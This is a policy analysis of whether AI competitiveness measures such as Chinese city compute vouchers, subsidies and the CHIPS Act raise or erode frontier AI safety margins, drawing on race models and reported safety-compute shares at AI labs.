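# Which AI competitiveness measures raise frontier safety and which erode it

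## What the levers are and how they can change safety

A competitiveness lever is a domestic public measure meant to strengthen a country's AI industry, such as a subsidy, a visa rule or a government purchase. Most of these measures aim at growth or national power, and any effect on safety is a side effect. That effect matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because those models pose the gravest risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control).

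Five levers cover most of the ground:

- Compute subsidies make chips, data centres and electricity cheaper for AI companies. Beijing covers up to 30 percent of compute costs and Shenzhen up to 50 percent, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026).
- Public datasets give developers material to train on. The American Genesis Mission opens federal scientific data to AI models.
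- Talent visas widen the pool of engineers and researchers. The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled workers from abroad.
- Procurement makes the state a customer. The Pentagon buys access to frontier models from the companies that train them.
- Funding for standards and evaluation pays for structured tests of what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. The British government runs an AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for this purpose.

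### The safety margin and its stand-ins

The safety margin is how far a developer's safeguards, testing and safety research exceed what the dangers of its models require. It is negative when they fall short. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formalizes a closely related idea. It treats safety as a threshold that rises at a steady rate. The risk of disaster is zero when the most capable model is below the threshold, and grows with the model's distance above it. The risk continues during a pause, because a dangerous model that already exists stays dangerous until safety catches up.

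Nobody can measure that distance directly, so anyone who wants to judge a lever has to use stand-ins.

The share of resources that goes to safety is the easiest lever to quantify. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Claude developer Anthropic, proposes tracking how labs divide their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate of about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one July week. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes 5 percent of all compute in his reference case, which is equivalent to 9 percent when compute used to serve customers is excluded. Gan also cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, over four years, and a call by Yoshua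 Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets.

These shares are unreliable measures of effort. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a lab can devote a small share of its chips but a larger share of its people to safety. Gan notes that outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capability research, which makes models more able, and that good safety research sometimes advances capability too.

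Time is another stand-in for safety, measured as the weeks a developer spends testing before release or holding back its next model. But the length of a delay can be a poor guide to the safety gained. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran that delay through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect.

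The last stand-in, the lead over rivals, measures whether a developer has room to stop and test without losing its place. Most of the theory below is about whether a developer that is well ahead does so.

### Why races wear safety down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of the problem. A race here means a contest in which finishing first brings a reward, so each developer gains by moving faster than its rivals.

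"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

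Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, which measures how much capability matters relative to cutting safety. Winning instead of seeing a rival win is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it now runs a higher risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(e × n), with a ceiling of 1. Below that ceiling, safety falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because cutting safety adds less to a team's chance of winning when capability matters more.

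Knowledge of rivals is the surprising part. When teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones gamble. When everyone knows everyone's, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
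|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, and the pattern has exceptions. Adding teams lowers the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to come first. With little enmity and a low μ, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge.

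A more serious objection to Armstrong and colleagues' model is that the top score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest in which a small lead only improves the odds of winning. Rivals who learn that they are far apart then feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, while rivals who learn that they are close cut more. The second effect dominates only when a tiny lead is almost decisive. Otherwise, open information is safer than private information. This supports government funding for testing models and sharing the results, as long as luck matters in AI progress.

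### When a leader can afford caution

In the full-knowledge version of the Armstrong model, a lead translates directly into safety. The relationship is less simple in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, where the laggard can choose when to gamble. In their model, two rival states learn about a dangerous technology step by step. In each period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

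The result depends on how hostile the two sides are and how capable the laggard is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, the laggard doesn't cut them, and a clear lead is safer than a close race. If hostility is high and the laggard is capable, the laggard gambles on cutting corners, and the leader may then rush to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, the risk falls if the laggard catches up. A policy that widens a lead can therefore do good or harm, depending on who is behind and how desperate they are.

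In the same model, safety research can leave the world worse off by making rivals more willing to deploy. In one worked example with fairly low enmity, both sides deploy at their limit whenever doing so carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, both wait while one is behind in the safest equilibrium. Research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent would therefore move them from waiting to deploying. Stafford et al. call this risk compensation. The effect fades once a technology is safe enough, or where enmity is so high that everyone deploys regardless.

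Fudenberg and Koh study when a profit-seeking leader would slow down voluntarily. In their pacing equilibrium, the leader races to some distance above the safety threshold, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. Pacing holds only if the leader fears disaster enough. When the hazard is low, both firms race. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one happens depends on expectations. Faster safety progress widens the range in which pacing holds, but racing remains possible however fast safety advances.

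There is little direct evidence on behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a repeated two-player race in which a safe move gained one step and an unsafe move gained one and a half but carried a growing chance of a setback. Players who were ahead tended to play safer, and players who fell behind took more risks. An opponent's unsafe move in the previous round was the most reliable predictor of an unsafe reply. But the experiment did not support either of its preregistered hypotheses. The finding about position comes from a later exploratory analysis, and its statistical significance depends on which controls the analysis includes. It fits the theory but is weak evidence about companies with boards and investors.

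### Four routes from a lever to the safety margin

A lever can change how close the race is or how much the winner gains. A subsidy that brings a distant follower into contention adds a team, and a big exclusive contract raises the value of coming first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting the industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Public purchasing, along with taxes on development, can also encourage rivals to cooperate, according to work by Naudé and Dimitri cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how a model developer can respond to a subsidy for its customers by raising its licence fee, so money meant for users may end up with frontier developers.

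Levers can also affect safety by changing the relative cost of safety work. Cheaper compute lowers the cost of both testing and training, and a formal model by Jensen and colleagues examines how developers divide the savings between them. Money earmarked for safety targets it more directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares the options: subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but need public funds, while audits and fines need no public funds but may slow AI adoption by reducing profits. Talent visas can also lower the relative cost of safety work if they bring in people who do it.

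Some levers carry conditions that a recipient must meet to get or keep public money, access or a contract. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred chip companies that took its subsidies from building new factories for the most advanced chips in China. That condition served national security, but a government could similarly require testing or incident reports. A condition's force depends on how much the recipient wants what the government offers.

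Finally, a lever can change who checks the developers. Without outside checks, the public and rival firms see only the models a company has released. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a tacit truce more tempting. Evaluators with access to internal models shorten the time that progress stays hidden. But the Armstrong result is that exact knowledge of a close rival can intensify the race, so it matters whether evaluators publish a developer's safety practices or its precise position.

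### Would the industry spend a lead on safety?

People who agree on most of this still disagree about whether to strengthen the home industry. One camp holds that only a leader has the slack that safety requires. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company at the front can make its rivals more careful, because they copy practices that attract recruits and customers. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a formal argument for valuing one country's lead over another: a follower that breaks an agreement must first close the gap, which gives the leader time to respond.

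This camp can point to the six-week delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing it as a large sacrifice in a field where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead over China is six to twelve months, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of it in calendar time.

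The other camp expects industry support mostly to speed up AI development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race cuts the time available for making AI controllable and draws money and people away from safety research. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so even a leader who used its whole lead for safety would need an agreement with China. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports that Anthropic would pause development only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. Amodei himself concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

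Much of the dispute is about which rivals a lever slows down. Domestic levers usually affect all of a country's frontier developers at once. They may lengthen the country's lead over foreign competitors, but a subsidy open to every domestic developer does not change a company's lead over its closest rivals, which are mostly domestic and a few months behind. No single company controls the national lead, so it becomes a safety margin only if something makes the domestic companies slow down together, which a lever without conditions does not do.

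### Public sums and private spending

A lever's effect depends partly on its size relative to what the companies already spend. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that figure from the company's October share-offering papers, and by November Fortune put Anthropic's total future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, at about $895 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that the four largest cloud companies are on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

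Public programmes are small by comparison. The CHIPS Act, one of the largest industrial subsidies in recent American history, set aside about 53 billion dollars for semiconductors over several years, roughly a seventeenth of Anthropic's commitments. The British government started the body that became UK AISI with 100 million pounds in 2023, an amount Anthropic now spends on compute in just over a day.

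General support on this scale can hardly change how fast a frontier developer moves, though it can matter a good deal to a smaller company trying to reach the frontier. Support targeted at safety can make a larger difference, because safety work uses such a small part of a developer's compute. Gan cites one frontier lab's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If that ratio and the 6 percent July share both held for Anthropic over a full year, its safety compute would cost around 1.75 billion dollars. An extra billion dollars a year would then raise the company's total compute spending by 2.5 percent, but if it all went to safety, it would raise safety compute by more than half. A company that receives free compute for safety can move its own chips to other work, so how much of that increase lasted would depend on additionality,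 the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public measure.

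## Compute vouchers in Chinese cities and a model of half-price compute

Several Chinese cities issue compute vouchers that cover part of what a company pays to rent chips for building AI models. The company either sets the voucher against its rental contract or claims the money back afterwards. Vouchers are among the simplest competitiveness measures because they make compute cheaper and let the company decide how much of it goes to capability research and how much to safety. Their effect on safety depends on how much they actually lower the price for developers near the frontier, and on how those developers divide the extra compute.

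### Who gets a voucher, and on what terms

The best-known sum, 100 million yuan a year (about 14 million dollars), comes from the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a zone in the south-east of the city. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* attributes it to the city government, but the city runs a separate scheme. Under the zone's guide for applicants, *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), organisations can get back up to 30 percent of what they spent on AI computing in the first half of 2026, with a ceiling of 20 million yuan per company per year. Companies, public institutions and civic organisations qualify if they operate inside the zone and have had no serious administrative penalty or criminal record in three years. They must rent the computing from an unrelated supplier, and the refund covers the chips but not storage or networking.

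The city government's own scheme has four tracks, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券政策申报说明* for 2026. Research institutes working on robots, AI agents, AI for science or models that predict how a physical environment behaves can claim up to half their computing bill. Companies with projects on national or city priority lists can claim up to 20 percent. Open-source projects can claim the same share, but the maximum payment is much lower. Companies with newly registered models get 10 percent. National, city and district subsidies together may not exceed half the cost of any one contract.

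Shenzhen issues "training vouchers" for renting AI computing. In December 2024 the city set aside up to 500 million yuan (68.6 million dollars) a year for developing and training models, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). The measures run for two years, so they lapse in December 2026 unless renewed. Any company, university or research institute incorporated in Shenzhen can apply if it rents at least 500,000 yuan of AI computing a year. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025) sets the voucher at up to 50 percent of the contract, or 60 percent for a company less than a year old. The holder gives the voucher to its compute supplier, which redeems it from the city after delivering the service.

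All these schemes cap the subsidy each recipient can get. The cap matters more than the headline percentage because a company that has reached it pays full price for every additional chip.

| Scheme | Share of the bill | Ceiling per recipient | Bill at which the ceiling applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing development zone, 2026 | 30% | 20 million yuan | 67 million yuan |
| Beijing city, research institutes, 2026 | 50% | 30 million yuan | 60 million yuan |
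| Beijing city, priority projects, 2026 | 20% | 5 million yuan | 25 million yuan |
| Beijing city, open-source projects, 2026 | 20% | 1 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| Beijing city, newly registered models, 2026 | 10% | 300,000 yuan | 3 million yuan |
| Shenzhen, 2025 | 50% | 10 million yuan | 20 million yuan |
| Shenzhen, company under a year old, 2025 | 60% | 10 million yuan | 17 million yuan |

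Shenzhen's half-price offer applies only to about the first $2.7 million of a compute bill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cites reporting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. Chinese developers spend less, but one that competes at the frontier still spends far more than Shenzhen's limit. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, Shenzhen's yearly voucher budget would last about 15 hours.

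The schemes are growing, though. Beijing's 2024 city voucher paid at most 20 percent and 2 million yuan, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券补贴政策申报说明*. Shenzhen's 2024 ceiling was 2 to 3 million yuan, according to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024). Shanghai went further in July 2025 with 600 million yuan of vouchers. Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), city and district money together cover up to the whole rent for at most a year, on the principle of helping companies while they are young and small.

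The vouchers are not aimed at the leading developers. Young companies get the highest subsidy rates, and the rule against renting from a related supplier excludes developers that train on their own chips or their parent company's. The vouchers most likely benefit start-ups and institutes that would otherwise train less or not at all.

### Conditions that repeat the law

The voucher terms barely address safety. The Beijing development zone asks about penalties, premises and invoices, but not about the model. Shenzhen requires projects that raise issues of research ethics or science security to follow national law and supply any approvals it requires. Its 2025 examples were clinical, biological, information and ecological research, and the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) added AI to the list. But the seven points that officials check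 on an application, listed in the bureau's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*, are all administrative, such as legal status, double funding and complete paperwork.

Beijing's city scheme comes closest to a safety condition. Applicants must prove that they have filed or registered their model with the authorities, and in 2025 developers of general-purpose agents needed an approval number for generative AI services (Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, *算力券补贴申报说明*, 2025). Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must go through that process anyway, so the voucher gives them another reason to complete it but requires no testing beyond what the law does.

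Shenzhen's vouchers pay for training, and for running a model only to check the results of training, so a company can't use them to serve customers. Safety tests on a half-trained model and any amount of capability research would both seem to qualify, so the company still chooses between them.

### What the money buys

The Chinese vouchers prompted a formal study of whether compute subsidies are worth their cost. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Sihan Qian, Amit Mehra and Dengpan Liu model one foundation-model company that sells its services to two competing firms, such as two makers of legal assistants. Each firm fine-tunes the model by training it further on the firm's own data. More data makes a better product but costs more. The model company pays for the computing and the firm pays for cleaning the data, and both costs rise with the square of the data volume.

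A subsidy that covers part of the computing lowers the price of fine-tuning. The firms then use more data, product quality rises, and consumers always gain. The harder test is whether they gain more than the government spends. Qian and his co-authors find that they can only when compute and data-cleaning costs are both fairly low. When data is expensive to clean, cheap compute does little to make firms use more of it. When compute itself is very expensive, fine-tuning stays costly even after the subsidy. The rate matters too: the net gain grows with the subsidy at first, then shrinks, and turns negative if the government covers too much. (A later passage in the paper recommends subsidies when costs are high, which contradicts both the formal result and the explanation of it.)

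The foundation-model company always profits from the subsidy. Its customers can lose because better products bring more usage, and the company then charges more for that usage. As chips get cheaper over time, a subsidy that was a poor use of public money can become a good one.

All of this concerns consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. The model treats quality as one-dimensional, so an improvement that also makes the product more dangerous counts only as a gain. A city treasurer can use the study to judge when vouchers are good value, but it doesn't cover how developers split their compute.

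### A race in which compute buys both performance and safety

That question is the subject of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each one buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance and safety. Write Xp for the compute it spends on performance and Xs for the compute it spends on safety. Then:

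- Performance is p = B × Xp^β.
- Safety is s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, four times the compute gives twice the output. Jensen and colleagues chose this form for performance because experiments on large neural networks show roughly this pattern. They had much less evidence for using it for safety.

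The most important parameter is θ, the strength of the safety-performance tradeoff. When θ is zero, a more capable model is no harder to keep safe. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on safety. When θ is negative, more capable models are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low for self-driving cars, since few people will buy a car that drives well but crashes.

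Safety, s, is the odds against the developer causing a disaster. If s is 9, the odds are 9 to 1, and the chance of safety is s/(1 + s), or 90 percent.

The race itself works like a lottery in which performance buys tickets. A developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by everyone's performance added together, so with one rival half as good it wins two times in three. This makes the race softer than in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where the top score always wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If anyone causes a disaster, nobody collects the prize and each developer also pays a cost d. With q for the chance of winning and σ for the chance that no disaster happens, a developer's expected payoff is

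σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp).

In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so σ is the product of every developer's chance of being safe. In a second version, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Several results depend on which version applies.

### When cheaper compute makes everyone less safe

Suppose the price of compute changes for all developers equally, and that they are identical. Jensen and colleagues' first claim is that dearer compute then raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Below that threshold, cheaper compute raises safety. (Their introduction words the condition the other way round, but the formal claim, the derivation and the accompanying graph all agree on this version.)

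If a developer multiplies both Xs and Xp by c, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). The extra safety compute raises the odds at rate α, while the extra performance compute lowers them at rate θβ because the developer now has a more capable system to keep safe. When θβ is larger than α, scaling up both kinds of compute makes the developer less safe.

If α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Suppose a developer starts with safety odds of 9 to 1 and quadruples both kinds of compute, which doubles its performance. The additional safety compute would double the odds if performance stayed the same, but doubled performance divides them by 2^θ. With θ = 1.5, that divisor is about 2.8, so the odds fall to about 6.4 to 1 and the chance of safety drops from 90 percent to about 86 percent. With θ = 0.5, the divisor is about 1.4, so the odds rise to about 12.7 to 1 and the chance of safety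 rises to about 93 percent.

This example holds the split of compute fixed, but real developers would adjust it. Solving the model's equilibrium conditions for two identical developers, with independent risks and a disaster cost d of 0.5, gives smaller changes in the same direction. Each case in the table starts at a 90 percent chance of safety per developer.

| Tradeoff θ | Both inputs quadrupled, split fixed | Price cut to a quarter, developers choose the split | Price halved, developers choose the split |
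|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1.5 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 89.4% |

The adjustment works against the initial change. As a developer's odds worsen, each unit of safety compute prevents more risk, so the developer shifts compute towards safety. At θ = 1.5, the share for safety grows from a half to about 58 percent when the price falls to a quarter. These numbers depend on the chosen d, but halving the price for everyone, as Shenzhen does up to its ceiling, appears to move safety by a percentage point or less in either direction unless the tradeoff is much further from the threshold.

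The model predicts that a capped voucher has no effect on a developer above the ceiling, because the voucher is then a fixed gift that changes neither the price of the next unit of compute nor what that unit achieves. This prediction assumes that developers have all the money they want to spend. A start-up short of cash, the kind of company the cities are trying to reach, would probably spend the gift on more training.

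### Helping one developer instead of all

Governments can also favour particular companies. Jensen and colleagues examine three ways of doing this. In their illustrations of two of them, the favoured developer pays half its rival's price for compute.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to certainty, provided the developers lose something in a disaster. With nearly free compute, one company gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, so it no longer needs to put everything into performance and can use its cheap compute for safety. But this takes a huge subsidy. Unless θ is low, a modest one makes a safe outcome less likely, much as a general price cut does, because the favoured company races harder until it is far enough ahead to relax.

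The result also depends on the prize being fixed. If a company values more performance even without a rival, because a better model earns more money, it may never relax. That describes real AI companies fairly well. Another reason for doubt is that losers in the Jensen model merely fall behind, whereas in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model a capable and hostile laggard may gamble on a dangerous version.

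When a subsidy is of ordinary size and one developer is better than its rival at turning compute into performance, the safer one to help depends on θ. When the tradeoff is weak and either developer can cause a disaster, it is safer to help the weaker one, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the one behind to cut corners. When the tradeoff is strong, it is safer to help the stronger one, since a bigger lead eases some of the pressure. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which covers almost any realistic case.

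However, subsidising the stronger developer is not always better than offering no subsidy. In Jensen and colleagues' illustration, where one developer is twice as productive as the other, subsidising the stronger one is the best policy at a moderately strong tradeoff, but subsidising neither is best at a very strong one.

The Chinese vouchers go mostly to small companies in a country whose best models trail the American ones by some months. If being behind means being less productive, the cities are helping the weaker side of the race. In the model, that is the better choice only when the tradeoff is weak. A mayor in Shenzhen has no reason to subsidise an American developer instead, so the comparison matters more to someone asking whether frontier AI gets safer when every country subsidises its own companies.

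### Backing the careful company

Jensen and colleagues find it only partly true that a government that must help a developer should help the one that worries most about safety. The result depends on what "worries most" means.

One meaning is that the developer thinks safety takes a lot of compute. Suppose two identical developers both have a productivity at safety work, A, of 10. The realist believes this, while the optimist believes A is higher and so thinks it needs less safety compute than it does. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the realist is always safer when the optimist is extremely wrong, but helping the optimist can be safer when it is only somewhat wrong. If either developer can cause a disaster, helping the realist is not always safer, however far apart their beliefs are.

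The other meaning is that the developer thinks a disaster would be worse, so its d is higher. Here the intuition is wrong in a wide range of cases, because the less careful developer responds most to competitive pressure. If the government helps the careful developer, the less careful one spends less on safety to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up the difference. If the government helps the less careful developer, that one faces less pressure and spends more on safety, while the careful one keeps its standards because a disaster matters so much to it. In one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, where one developer's d is twice the other's, helping the less careful developer is safer at every level of θ. In another, with safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, helping the careful one is safer once θ is high enough.

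These results apply to developers that value safety only because a disaster would lose them the prize and bring a penalty. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared purely about safety would behave differently. The model also can't capture Dario Amodei's argument that rivals copy a careful leader, because its developers choose only once, all at the same time. Even so, it shows a weakness in the policy of giving money to the responsible company, since moderate help can make the other developers react in ways that reduce safety more than the help improves it.

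### How far to trust the model

Jensen and colleagues tested their four claims numerically rather than proving them. They computed the equilibrium at many combinations of parameters, concentrating on the ones they thought likely, and accepted a claim if it held at every combination. They call the results robust observations. Claim 1 is better supported than the others because the scaling argument behind it is simple algebra.

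The model's assumptions are a bigger worry than its method. Compute is the only input, though developers also need people and data. The race lasts one period, so nobody learns from an accident or reacts to a rival's progress. All developers know each other's abilities and beliefs. No developer can enter or leave, which is the most serious gap for judging vouchers. Their main effect may be to bring in companies that would otherwise have stayed out, and more rivals can mean less safety. The model also takes the price of compute as given, so it leaves open who gains from a subsidy when chips are scarce.

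With people left out, safety work that depends mostly on researchers' time will respond weakly to extra compute, so α will be low. A low α lowers the threshold α/β, so even a mild tradeoff is enough for cheap compute to reduce safety.

### How strong is the tradeoff?

Jensen and colleagues cite little evidence on θ. They rely mainly on a 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained chatbots to be helpful and harmless and found that both qualities improved in similar ways as the models got bigger. If that held generally, cheaper compute would be good for safety.

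There are reasons to doubt that it does. A harmless chatbot declines rude or dangerous requests, and scale helps it recognise them. But for the gravest dangers, the need for a safeguard arises only with the ability to do harm. A model too weak to plan a cyberattack needs no safeguard against planning one. Customers also notice when a product is unreliable, which is why θ may be low for cars, but they cannot notice a small chance that a model will escape control. So θ could be low for the faults that buyers see and high for catastrophic ones, which are the ones that matter for the safety margin.

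Measuring θ directly would require knowing the risk from several models of different ability, with the same effort spent on securing each. Developers do not publish the risk or the effort in comparable form. The nearest available figure is the share of compute they give to safety, which shows how they respond to the tradeoff but not how strong it is.

### What share of compute does safety get?

OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of compute to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, is the best-known reason to be cautious about such figures. Fortune (2024) reported, from about half a dozen sources, that OpenAI never kept the promise. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". A later investigation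 in *The New Yorker* put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. Because that figure is second-hand, it deserves less weight than *Fortune*'s reporting.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would soon have been a much smaller share of its total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a common unit.) If the pledge referred to roughly the 2023 amount, 20 percent of it was about 21,000 chips, a little over 1 percent of the company's compute two years later. Because total compute can grow this fast, a government that wanted to set a condition on safety compute would do better to ask for a share than a fixed quantity.

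EconoTimes reports that in one week of July 2026, safety used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute, while research driven by AI systems themselves used about 12 percent. Anthropic expects these shares to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down. If so, the 6 percent partly reflects competitive pressure, not only the company's view of how much compute safety needs.

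The Jensen model offers a rough interpretation of that figure. With two identical developers, α equal to β and a disaster cost of 0.5, a developer that gives safety 6 percent of its compute is behaving as though its odds of avoiding a disaster were about 65 to 1. If compute is much less useful for safety than for performance, with α a tenth of β, the same 6 percent implies odds between 7 and 11 to 1, depending on θ. This second reading agrees better with Anthropic's view that safety research needs less compute than training does. It is also more worrying for compute subsidies, because the threshold α/β falls to 0.1 and almost any positive tradeoff makes cheaper compute harmful. A model with two players and one input is too simple to establish which reading is right, but it does show that a small safety share is not reassuring.

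Other proxies suggest the same thing but add little precision. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Olson (2026) made a rough estimate that the people working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, classifies each company's publications as safety or other work and tracks the share over time. It warns about comparing companies because the Google DeepMind figures come from a fuller list of papers, while those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from selected blog posts.

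In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to get better numbers. Each company would log every computing job, convert the hours into a common unit and sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Work that helps both safety and capability would count as capability work, so that a company could not improve its score by relabeling such work. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be as large as Anthropic's whole reported safety share. The audits could then verify a big shift in how a company uses its chips, but not a small increase in safety work.

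Beijing and Shenzhen already have the beginnings of such a system. Beijing's city scheme makes applicants report which project used the compute, what it cost and what it was for. Shenzhen asks for evidence of the training and its results before it pays. Either city could add a line for safety testing to its forms, or subsidise compute used for safety testing at a higher rate. Unlike a general voucher, a higher rate would make safety work cheaper relative to performance work. It would also give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety testing, so the city would need auditors who can assess the technical work as well as the invoices.

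As they stand, the vouchers probably erode safety slightly. They help smaller developers train more without requiring extra safety work, but have little effect on the largest ones. The evidence is weak because it consists of the schemes' terms and a theoretical model whose result depends on a tradeoff that Jensen and colleagues did not measure.

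## Two American chip programmes, SEMATECH and the CHIPS Act

The United States has twice subsidised companies that make chips, through a research consortium called SEMATECH from 1987 and through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, whereas Chinese cities subsidise companies that rent them. SEMATECH is also a prominent case of a government paying rivals to do research together, as some people now want AI companies to do for safety.

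### How SEMATECH worked

Japanese chip makers took a large share of the world market in the early 1980s, and Pentagon advisers warned that American decline could threaten national security. In response, fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH (semiconductor manufacturing technology). *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that the Defense Department paid just under half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member owed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and could leave on two years' notice.

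The consortium worked on manufacturing methods and did not design or sell chips. It bought new equipment, tested it and passed the results to its members, so they did not each have to run the same tests. Members lent it about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who spent six months to two and a half years in Austin, Texas, then took what they had learned back to their companies.

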